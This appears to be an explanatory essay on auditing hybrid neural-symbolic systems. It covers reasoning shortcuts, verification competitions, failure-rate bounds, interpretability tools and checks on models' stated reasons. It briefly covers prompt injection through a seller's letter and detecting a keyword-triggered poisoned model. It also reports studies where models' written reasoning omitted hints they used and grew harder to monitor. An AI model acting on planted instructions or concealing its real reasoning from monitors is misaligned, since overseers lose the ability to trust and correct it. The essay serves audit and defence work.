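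With four labels, the tax office can test the rest of the program completely for a given seller by running it once with each label and checking the four bills. It can also record the model's mistakes in a table with 16 cells, one for each combination of the right label and the model's label. A few thousand past cases would fill the common cells. The 112 attributes, by contrast, have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, too many to test.

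A narrow interface also limits the damage from a bad output. A seller might hide instructions to the model in an attached letter. If the model can only return one of four labels, the worst result is one of four known bills, whereas it could be almost anything if the computer runs the model's output as a command. This protection weakens over many calls, since 1,000 labels can carry 2,000 bits.

A narrow interface discards information. The label "flat" doesn't include the model's reasons, how close the decision was, or the seller's mention of a third home. In the bird experiment, the strictest version of the 112-attribute system misidentified 24.0% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues trained both halves together, which let the network adjust the attributes to suit the task, the error rate fell to 19.9%.

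Part of that improvement may come from leakage, where a value carries information beyond the concept it is named for. A score of 0.62 for "black wings" could also encode information about the beak. Designers can reduce leakage by passing only yes or no, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites evidence that yes-or-no values also leak, but less.

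Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary. For example, no rule can reliably identify reptiles from a list of attributes that leaves out "scales", and designers rarely know every attribute they will need. This is a good argument about accuracy, but it's less convincing for a system that someone has to audit, because a reader of the rules can't see the leaked information. The designer should first try adding the missing attribute by name. If that fails, the designer should pass the extra information openly and count its full width.

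### Five choices, in order

The designer should first make the neural task as small as possible. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, suggests using networks to judge similarity and code to apply exact rules. For a customer's refund request, Yang puts a checkpoint at the refund amount, where a mistake costs money. In the tax office, the model should judge which home is the main one, while code counts the nights and computes the tax.

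*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can help to give a model small tasks. The researchers used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. Each call made a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It finished without an error. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and its errors are independent, a wrong move wins the vote only about once in a billion moves. The errors weren't fully independent, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting would have been hopeless if each call had made many moves, because a model that gets 99% of single moves right gets 1,000 in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts. A short program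 can solve this puzzle, and the researchers gave the model the strategy, so the result shows how to make a model follow instructions reliably, not how to make it judge well.

The designer should allow only the output values the task needs. A small set of values also makes it practical to vote across repeated calls, because two calls often return the same move but hardly ever the same paragraph. Code should reject any other output instead of trying to interpret it. Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, so they discarded them and called the model again.

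One of the allowed values should be "unsure", and somebody has to decide how readily the system uses it. Suh and colleagues added a checker, a second model that estimates the probability that each action is a mistake before the program takes it. The program stops if this probability reaches 0.78. With one checker, the program stopped wrongly in at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of 24 actions that it should have blocked. With another, it let through only 6 of the 24 but stopped wrongly in 9% to 25% of correct runs. The first checker may suit an office task, and the second a medical one.

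The program also needs a coded fallback for when the model answers "unsure", gives an invalid answer or gives no answer. The tax office can send the case to a clerk, and a car can slow down. Suh and colleagues' checker allows an action if the model answers neither yes nor no. This is convenient for office work but the wrong default for anything dangerous. Handing difficult cases to a general agent is also risky, because the hardest cases then go to the least auditable arrangement.

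The system should record the exact input to every call, along with the output and the model version. Suh and colleagues used a language model to find the step where a program first went wrong. The model was given the code and the screenshots, but not the scripts' printed output or the results of the yes-or-no checks. It found the right step or a neighbouring one in 9 of the 10 cases where the fault was visible on the screen, but failed in all 6 cases where the fault was inside a script. If the tax office keeps the scan with the output of 26,000, a clerk who gets a complaint can check the scan and see that the number written there is 20,000.

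## Checking that a symbol means what its name says

Suppose a self-driving car contains this rule:

```
if pedestrian or red_light:
    stop()
```

An auditor can prove in a minute that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but this protects people on the road only if the network makes `pedestrian` true when somebody is there. Grounding is the relation between a symbol and the things in the world that actually cause the network to output it. An auditor can't determine a symbol's grounding by reading the rule, because the car would drive the same if a programmer renamed `pedestrian` to `x17` throughout the code.

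### Names that do no work in the program

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) warned colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names that suggest abilities a program hasn't been shown to have. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understands anything.

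In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) makes a similar argument about models that people usually consider transparent. One example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels play no part in the mathematics, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings makes the diagram much harder to interpret. Wentworth concludes that finding out what a node labelled "tree" stands for is the same problem as finding out what a neuron stands for, and that with a neural network it is at least obvious that we don't know.

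One reader replied that the point was right but the title was too strong. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, although a model with a trillion is no easier than one with a quadrillion. Others argued that a known structure helps even without names, because it limits what the parts can do.

The tax rule shows how both sides can be right. If somebody replaced its names with random strings, an auditor could still trace a result, predict others and prove that a higher input never leads to a lower output, but couldn't tell that the rule computes a tax. So explicit code keeps most of its advantages without meaningful names, but somebody has to establish separately that its symbols match the world. An auditor can do this for a typed income by glancing at the form, but has to investigate what a symbol from a network means.

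### Right answers from wrong symbols

Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers of hybrid systems often label only the final answer, such as "stop". Training can then correct a wrong symbol only when it leads to a wrong answer. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still yields right final answers on the training task.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a formal definition. In simplified notation, let g be the true values of the symbols for some input, a(g) the values the network outputs, and r the rule that turns symbols into an answer. A grounding a that the network is able to learn is a reasoning shortcut if

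r(a(g)) = r(g) for every g in the training data, but a(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g.

The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The same network classifies each image separately, and a rule computes the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training data contain all four pairs of digits, but only the XOR is labelled. If the network always gives the same output for the same digit, there are four possible groundings.

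| Network's output for a 0 and for a 1 | Right answers if the label is the XOR | Right answers if the label is the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 and 0 (swapped) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Swapping both digits never changes whether they differ, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every XOR right, and more examples wouldn't expose the error. If the developers label the sum instead, only a network that reads both digits correctly gets every answer right. Two 0s must add up to 0, so the network must read a 0 as 0, and two 1s must add up to 2, so it must read a 1 as 1.

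The sum helps only if the training data include suitable pairs. If every example contains one 0 and one 1, the sum is always 1 and the swapped network passes again. The network's design also matters, because a network that looks at both images at once could read each of the four digit pairs as any of the four, which gives 256 possible groundings. Of these, 16 get every XOR right, and 15 of those are shortcuts. Training on the sum still leaves three shortcuts, including one that reads the two digits in reverse order.

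An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone labeled the symbols or only the answers, which combinations of symbols appeared in the training data, and whether the network read each object separately. With those facts, the auditor can look for a different assignment of names that would have produced the same answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, supply a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a logic puzzle, in which a task is free of shortcuts if exactly one grounding satisfies all the constraints. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in those constraints. The car's rule has an obvious symmetry, because swapping `pedestrian` and `red_light` around the "or" doesn't change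 the rule's result.

Some training signals are much worse than the XOR. Marra and colleagues describe a network that reads three digits and has to make the first two add up to the third, which it can do by reading every digit as 0. The tax office would have the same problem if it trained its form reader only to pass the check that wages plus interest equal total income, because a reader that outputs zero for every box would pass on every form.

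Good final answers can also hide a fair number of wrong symbols when no exact shortcut exists. Where one network reads k objects separately and the rule gives a different answer for each value when all k objects share it, as the sum does, Marconato and colleagues cite this limit for small error rates:

symbol error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/k)

In the worst case with two objects, an answer error of 1% is compatible with a symbol error of around 10%, times the constant. So 99% accuracy on the final task doesn't establish 99% accuracy on the symbols.

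### Pedestrians read as red lights

The car's rule allows a shortcut in which the network outputs `red_light` for red lights and pedestrians alike, and never outputs `pedestrian`. The car still stops every time it should. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine what happens if engineers reuse this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency:

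```
if pedestrian or (red_light and not emergency):
    stop()
```

The new rule is correct, but when somebody steps in front of the ambulance during an emergency, `pedestrian` is false and `red_light` is true, so the ambulance keeps going. An auditor could have a valid proof that the ambulance always stops when `pedestrian` is true, and the vehicle would still be dangerous. The original car's log would also be wrong, because it would record a red light as the reason for stopping at a green one.

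The ambulance is a thought experiment, but the same study also measured how accurate the symbols were on images from real driving. The hybrid system had to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 yes-or-no symbols and a set of safety rules. When it was trained only on the right actions, its F1 score was 71.4 out of 100 for actions but only 39.4 for symbols. For some actions, it gave the same symbols to every scene. The safety rules held throughout because the explicit part of the system enforced them on whatever symbols it received.

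Shortcuts are also common when the data cover every case. The researchers trained three kinds of hybrid system on two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, and kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each. On the XOR, all of the runs had learned a shortcut. On the sums, between 82.9% and 100% had. When the researchers made the systems read each bit or digit separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks. (Three bits are easier than two here, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three always changes the XOR.)

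Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In another test, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. One system got almost every sum right, scoring 99.3, but identified almost every digit incorrectly, scoring 0.2.

These high rates show that a network has no general tendency to find the intended meaning when another one fits equally well. But researchers chose the tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the rates don't measure how common shortcuts are in commercial systems.

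### Symbols invented to suit the program

A reasoning shortcut can occur only when a rule allows several groundings. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader problem called symbol hallucination, in which a network trained through a program outputs symbols that aren't in the input but lead to the right answer. This includes cases where the program is faulty, so only wrong symbols can produce the right answer.

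In one task, a system must work out how two people in a short story are related. For one story, a language model extracted the correct facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive an answer from them. A network trained through the same program output that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which the story didn't support, and the program then gave the right answer. The network had learned to compensate for a gap in the rules. An auditor who checked only final answers would have preferred the system with the trained network, despite the unsupported fact.

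Stein and colleagues examined the cases where the trained hybrid was right and a hybrid using a prompted model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was wrong. The trained hybrid had the correct symbols in none of these cases on the family task, 14% on questions about pictures of simple objects, and 16% on identifying plants from their leaves. These figures cover only the selected cases, so they don't give overall error rates. But they show that the trained hybrid's extra right answers mostly didn't come from recognizing the symbols more accurately.

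The leaf program decides by the leaf's edge, shape and texture. People who looked at the disputed leaves judged the trained network wrong on 58.8% of edges and 60.0% of shapes. For texture the figure was 46.7%, but the judges agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). If people can't tell from a photograph whether a leaf is glossy, nobody can check a symbol called `glossy` against photographs, and the designer should probably remove it.

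### Accurate symbols that carry extra information

A symbol can also be accurate and still leak information about something else. For example, the bird recogniser's score for `black_wings` might also encode the length of the beak. If the score is 0.91 for a long beak and 0.93 for a short one, anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "yes" will find the symbol right every time and miss the leak. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that concept bottleneck models are still prone to leakage when few of the symbols have labels.

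The width of the interface limits how much information can leak through it. A yes-or-no value can carry 1 bit, while a score from 0 to 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry about 6.7 bits. The 112 bird attributes can therefore carry about 746 bits as scores, compared with 112 as yes-or-no values, so up to 634 bits could hold information that the attributes' names don't describe.

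Auditors can estimate how much the system relies on the extra information. They take all the test birds that really have black wings, shuffle their `black_wings` scores among them, and run the rest of the system again. Every bird still has a score that belongs to a black-winged bird, so the results should hardly change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, for example, the scores were carrying something besides wing colour. Some of that may be harmless, such as how clearly each photograph shows the wings.

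Explicit code with a fixed threshold checks only whether the network's output is above or below that threshold, so it ignores any extra information in the exact value. Leakage is therefore mainly a risk when a later part of the system is also learned, or when developers train the network through the rule, so that its yes-or-no answers can come to carry extra information.

### Four tests of a symbol

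The auditor should first have people label the correct value of each symbol on a sample of inputs. The sample should include cases where one symbol is true and the other is false, which are rare in ordinary footage. For the car, the auditor could pick 100 frames with only a pedestrian, 100 with only a red light, 100 with both and 100 with neither. If the network reported every pedestrian as a red light, the car would still act correctly in all 400. But `red_light` would be right in only 300 frames, and `pedestrian` in only the 200 without a pedestrian.

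The labels also show whether the network has merged symbols. If m combinations occur in the sample and the network outputs p different ones, Bortolotti and colleagues' measure of collapse is 1 − p/m. Here the network outputs two combinations instead of four, so the collapse is 0.5. A network that swapped the two names would score 0, so a low collapse doesn't prove that the names are right. A swap is easy to repair by renaming the outputs, but renaming can't separate symbols that the network has merged.

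In the next test, the auditor changes one thing at a time. The auditor takes a frame with a pedestrian and a green light, and forces `red_light` to false. A correctly grounded car still stops because `pedestrian` is true, but the car with the shortcut drives on. The auditor can also edit the pedestrian out of the picture and check that `pedestrian` changes while the other symbols stay the same, although clumsy editing may cause the network to make errors.

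Then the auditor can run the same network under a second program in which the suspect symbols have different effects. The ambulance rule would work as the second program, on recorded footage or in a simulator. For the two-image XOR, the sum is a good second program because a swapped network would get only half the answers right. A second program with the same symmetry, such as one that only tests whether two digits are equal, is useless because the swapped network passes it too.

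The fourth test needs no labels of symbols. The developers train several networks from different random starting points until all give good final answers, then measure how often the networks agree on each symbol. Disagreement shows that the task left the symbol's meaning open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the meaning is fixed, because it can happen by chance. If each XOR network were equally likely to learn the correct or the swapped grounding, five would all agree one time in 16, and ten only one time in 512. But real networks may all tend to learn the same shortcut. A method called bears therefore rewards the networks for disagreeing on symbols while keeping their final answers right, and Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. The symbols the networks disagree on most are also the best ones to pay people to label.

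### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on the symbols | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each object separately | Little, if the objects are easy to separate | Shortcuts on sums of two digits fell from 83–100% of runs to none | On a street, something first has to find the objects |
| Reward varied outputs | Almost nothing | Symbol F1 on driving images rose from 39.4 to 48.1 | No guarantee that the varied outputs are right |
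| Add a constraint to the rules | An expert's time | Can break a symmetry completely | Often no true constraint is available |
| Train on a second task | Answers for that task | Symbol F1 on three pairs of digits rose from 0 to at least 98 when the network had to predict products as well as sums | A suitable second task can be hard to find |
| Label a few examples of each symbol | As little as one label per symbol | In theory as good as full labelling, if each symbol's examples look alike to the network | Did not prevent all shortcuts on driving images |
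| Label the symbols throughout | The most human work | Symbol F1 on driving images rose from 39.4 to 60.5 | F1 for actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2 |

An extra constraint can stop a network from using a symbol for the wrong thing. Suppose one of the car's rules is that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that outputs `red_light` for a pedestrian at a green light then breaks that rule, and training will penalise it. This doesn't work for addition, because any rule that excluded the wrong digits would change what addition means.

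Choosing the second task also takes some care. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and get both sums right. Also training it on the products, 20 and 6, rules out that reading. A network that swaps 4 and 5 would still pass, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, though Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that only the correct reading is left. One more example, such as 4 + 2 = 6, would rule out the remaining misreadings.

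Another easy remedy is to change the interface between the network and the logic. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each network output to exactly one logical symbol and found significantly fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with earlier methods that pass soft probabilities.

It makes sense to start with separate reading and any true constraints, then use the labelling budget on symbols where a mistake could hurt someone. A car needs to distinguish a person from a light, but it may never need to distinguish a fallen branch from a traffic cone. None of the four remedies tried on the driving images prevented every shortcut, and even a network trained directly on symbol labels reached only 60.3. Poor labels for the symbols involved in turning left were partly to blame.

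### Whether pretrained models remove the problem

Stein and colleagues propose prompting a large pretrained model instead of training one through the rule. The prompt might be "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?", and explicit code uses the answer. Because the model isn't trained through the rule, it isn't rewarded for symbols that merely fit the rule. Its pretraining also paired the word "pedestrian" with a huge variety of pictures, which works much like labeling the symbol and training on many tasks at once.

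In early 2025, this approach beat trained hybrids by 39 percentage points on the family task and 15 on the pictures of objects, but lost by 11 to 31 points on handwritten sums, handwritten formulas and leaves. Some of those losses reflect well on this approach, because the trained networks had apparently scored higher by memorising quirks of the data, such as an ambiguous scrawl that looked like a 1 but was labelled 2. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better on all five tasks.

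Pretraining thus removes the main cause of reasoning shortcuts, but the symbols can still be wrong. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which pretrained models got some basic visual concepts wrong. Shortcuts could also return if developers later fine-tune the model on final answers alone.

The meaning a model has learned for a word may also differ from the one the designer intended. A pretrained model might not classify a man on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, although the car has to stop for him. In the tax office, a language model may treat "principal residence" as the place where a seller's family lives, while the regulations ordinarily go by where the seller spends most of the year. The people who label the test cases should therefore work from the regulations. If they rely on the everyday meaning, their labels will match the model's output and the test will miss the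 error.

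## Auditing the neural component itself

Labelled samples can show that `pedestrian` has the right meaning in the frames people checked, but the car will process far more frames than anyone can label. To learn about the rest, an auditor can look for a proof that covers every input in some range, a statistical bound from many trials, or evidence inside the network. If the component is a language model, the auditor can also ask it to explain its output.

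### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form of the statement:

*For every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.*

Here f is the network, P describes a set of inputs and Q describes the acceptable outputs.

The simplest method works out the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose a tiny network tells a 4 from a 9 by measuring the ink at two points, a and b, near the top of the digit, on a scale from 0 to 10. It has two neurons:

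```
h1 = max(0, 2*a + b - 7)
h2 = max(0, a - b)
score = h1 - h2          # above 0 means "9"
```

On one test image a is 6 and b is 5, so h1 is 10, h2 is 1 and the score is 9, which means the answer is "9". The auditor wants to know whether a scanner that makes each point up to 1 unit lighter or darker could change the answer. Then a is between 5 and 7, and b is between 4 and 6. The smallest possible h1 is 2 × 5 + 4 − 7 = 7, and the largest possible h2 is 7 − 4 = 3, so the score is at least 4. This proves that the answer stays "9" for every combination in the range, including those nobody tested.

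If the ink can vary by 2 units, the same method fails. Now a is between 4 and 8, and b is between 3 and 7, so h1 is at least 4 and h2 is at most 5. The lowest score these bounds allow is −1. But no image has that score, because h1 is smallest when a is 4 and h2 is largest when a is 8, and a can't be both at once. A verifier can fix this by splitting the range:

| Range of a | Smallest h1 | Largest h2 | Lowest possible score |
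|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Both halves give a positive score, so the proof is complete. But splitting takes a lot of computation, because each split can double the number of cases. A network of 300 neurons that can each be on or off has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The best tools avoid most of them by passing formulas from layer to layer instead of plain ranges, because formulas can record how the neurons depend on one another.

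An annual competition measures how far these tools reach. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report these results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
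| Photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The aircraft questions once took anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Each now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The tool settled 36 of the 45 questions about road signs, but in each case it did so by finding a slightly altered image that the network misread, and it didn't prove any sign safe.

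A network with more weights can be easier to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the largest of the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. Vision transformers use attention, the mechanism behind language models, which is much harder to bound than simple neurons like h1 and h2. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, the test's designers had removed most images with a known counterexample, so the test was unlikely to expose a tool that reports proofs of false claims. ACT also gave 10 wrong verdicts elsewhere.

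Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported verdict, including the winner, which gave one. An auditor should therefore run two verifiers by different authors. This has become easier, because Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months, and Vibecheck gave no wrong verdicts. A smaller problem is that a proof may not hold on the computer that runs the network, because verifiers mostly reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) also points out that the standard file format for networks has no formal definition of what a file computes.

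Even when researchers train a network to be easy to verify, the proofs cover fewer images than the network classifies correctly. One of the competition's classifiers correctly labels 83.5% of a set of small colour photographs. For 66.0% of the set, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct if each pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of the set, and for the other 11% it found a change that makes the label wrong.

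Verifiers can also prove other properties. The winner settled all 194 questions about networks for databases and video streaming. Some were about whether a larger input always gives a larger output, much like the proof that a higher income never leads to a lower tax. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks on census records. For 87% to 89% of the people, the verifier proved that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, would not change the prediction. The verifier can't yet handle attention or networks that generate text one piece at a time, which rules out current language models.

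### Why nobody can prove that a network detects every pedestrian

A verifier needs a P(x) that a machine can check. A proof that a network is robust near a tested photograph uses "every pixel of x is within 2 steps of the same pixel in the photograph" as P(x) and "`pedestrian` still gets the highest score" as Q. The only human judgment is the photograph's original label, because everyone agrees that such small changes don't make the pedestrian disappear.

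To prove that a network "detects every pedestrian", P(x) would have to be "x shows a pedestrian". As with palm trees, nobody knows how to write that condition in terms of pixel values, and a team that did wouldn't need the network. A second network could supply the condition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both could miss the same person. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, noting that goals such as "do not harm humans" are too ambiguous to formalise and that single pixels have no meaning that could be used to express them. This probably helps explain why, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes, verification research has concentrated on robustness near given inputs.

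A proof about the range around one image can cover a vast number of images and still miss a small change in the scene. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. If the original shows a pedestrian in a dark coat, these don't include the same pedestrian one pixel further to the left, because that shift changes the values along the coat's edge by far more than two steps.

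Verification can cover more realistic changes if each image is described by the inputs to a program that draws it. In another of the competition's tests, a network draws a road scene from five numbers, the distance to a vehicle and four that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can check a whole range of scenes at once, and the competition's winner proved 8 of the 21 statements and refuted 12. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar method to turn a requirement about right turns into numerical bounds. These proofs cover only scenes that the drawing network can produce, so somebody still has to show that real streets look like them.

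The other way to get a meaningful proof is to give the network inputs whose meaning is already known. The aircraft networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A rule such as "if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, don't advise that the way is clear" can therefore be written as a condition on those numbers, and proving that the network obeys it proves something about safety, as long as the sensors are right. A designer who wants such a proof should try to place the network after the perception stage.

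### Counting failures

Testing doesn't require a formula for pedestrians, only people who can label the results. Suppose the network fails on a share p of inputs, and an auditor tests n random inputs without finding a failure. The chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

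p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an auditor can claim a failure rate below 1% after 300 trials without a failure. Claiming a rate below one in a million requires 3 million such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The tax office could manage 3 million trials, since a clerk who checks one digit a second would finish in 833 hours. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. In the US about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in 2024, so a car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher.

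The rule assumes the trials are independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 3 million frames in 28 hours. If it sees one pedestrian at a time, for five seconds each, those frames show only 20,000 people. The network tends to detect a given person in all of their frames or in none, so the bound is closer to 3/20,000, or one in about 6,700.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose that only 3,000 of the 3 million clean trials took place at night. Those 3,000 support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at night. If the car does 30% of its driving at night, the overall bound is about one in 3,300, which is 300 times weaker than one in a million. If none of the trials took place in snow, they give no bound for snow. Retraining changes the network, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts from zero.

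An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a network misbehaves only when the input contains one secret keyword, millions of ordinary trials will probably miss the problem. A proof is stronger because it covers every input in the declared range, including any an attacker picks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, singles out verification for this reason.

Conformal prediction is a related method that bounds the size of an error. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and its largest error on 99 random test frames is 2 metres. If the next frame comes from the same source, each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds 2 metres is at most 1%. The car's code can then treat every pedestrian as 2 metres closer than the estimate. The method works for any network and any pattern of errors, but like the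 rule of three, it fails when conditions change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests including such bounds in the interface specification, along with the conditions under which they apply.

Tumlin and colleagues used conformal bounds where an exact proof would take too long. For each of three properties of an object detector, they took 9,230 samples and computed a range of outputs in about two minutes. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of further samples will have outputs in that range. But the samples were tiny variations of a given photograph, so the result doesn't extend to other photographs, and an attacker could search for variations whose outputs fall outside the range.

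### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and its activations, which are the values its neurons take as it runs. Their most ambitious goal has been a complete account of how a network turns inputs into outputs, which would let an auditor predict what it will do on untested inputs.

For a while the most promising method split a language model's activations into many "features", each seeming to stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A feature's label evidently needs the same checks as a symbol's name.

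Two leading interpretability teams have since shifted towards more practical work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026, and now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in monitors. Lindsey doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

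One such tool is the Jacobian lens. It estimates how activity in a middle layer tends to affect the words a model produces later, and uses this to list the concepts active in that layer. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals these intermediate steps more reliably, mainly by discarding noisy data. The lens gives an auditor good leads, but if "pedestrian" is missing from the list, the model may still be using the concept in a form the lens can't read.

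Another approach is to have a language model read the weights. Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as plain text and told it that one had been poisoned. The poisoned model writes gibberish whenever its input contains a certain keyword. Astra couldn't run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

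Astra never found the keyword or described the bad behaviour. In the 10 successful runs, it found some very rare tokens whose values had been changed by training in one model but not in the other, and mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish. The task was also easier than a real audit, where the auditor has no clean version of the model for comparison and isn't told that something is wrong. Astra might do much better with code and other tools.

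The same researchers trained small networks to play games they had chosen or designed, including a version of Whac-A-Mole. Given only the weights, Astra worked out the positions of the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them rather than hitting them. A person can see most of what it got right in a simple heatmap of the first layer. This error matters more for an audit than the correct details, because the danger usually comes from what a network does rather than which parts of its input it uses.

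### Asking the model for its reasons

If the tax office asks its language model why it chose "flat" as a seller's principal residence and keeps the answer on file, that explanation is just more output from the same network. Nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the label.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models a series of example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers hid hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Another Anthropic study that year compared a model's explanation with its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total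 with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the one.

Those models are old, and newer ones may describe their reasons more accurately. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, those steps must contain part of the real computation, but a model that doesn't need them can leave out whatever decided the answer.

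An auditor can test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts of a case. If the stated reason for choosing the flat is that the seller spent 260 nights there, the auditor can swap the number of nights between the flat and the house and change nothing else. If the label stays the same, the nights probably weren't the reason. The auditor can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the seller's name. If no label changes in 300 random cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on how often that change matters.

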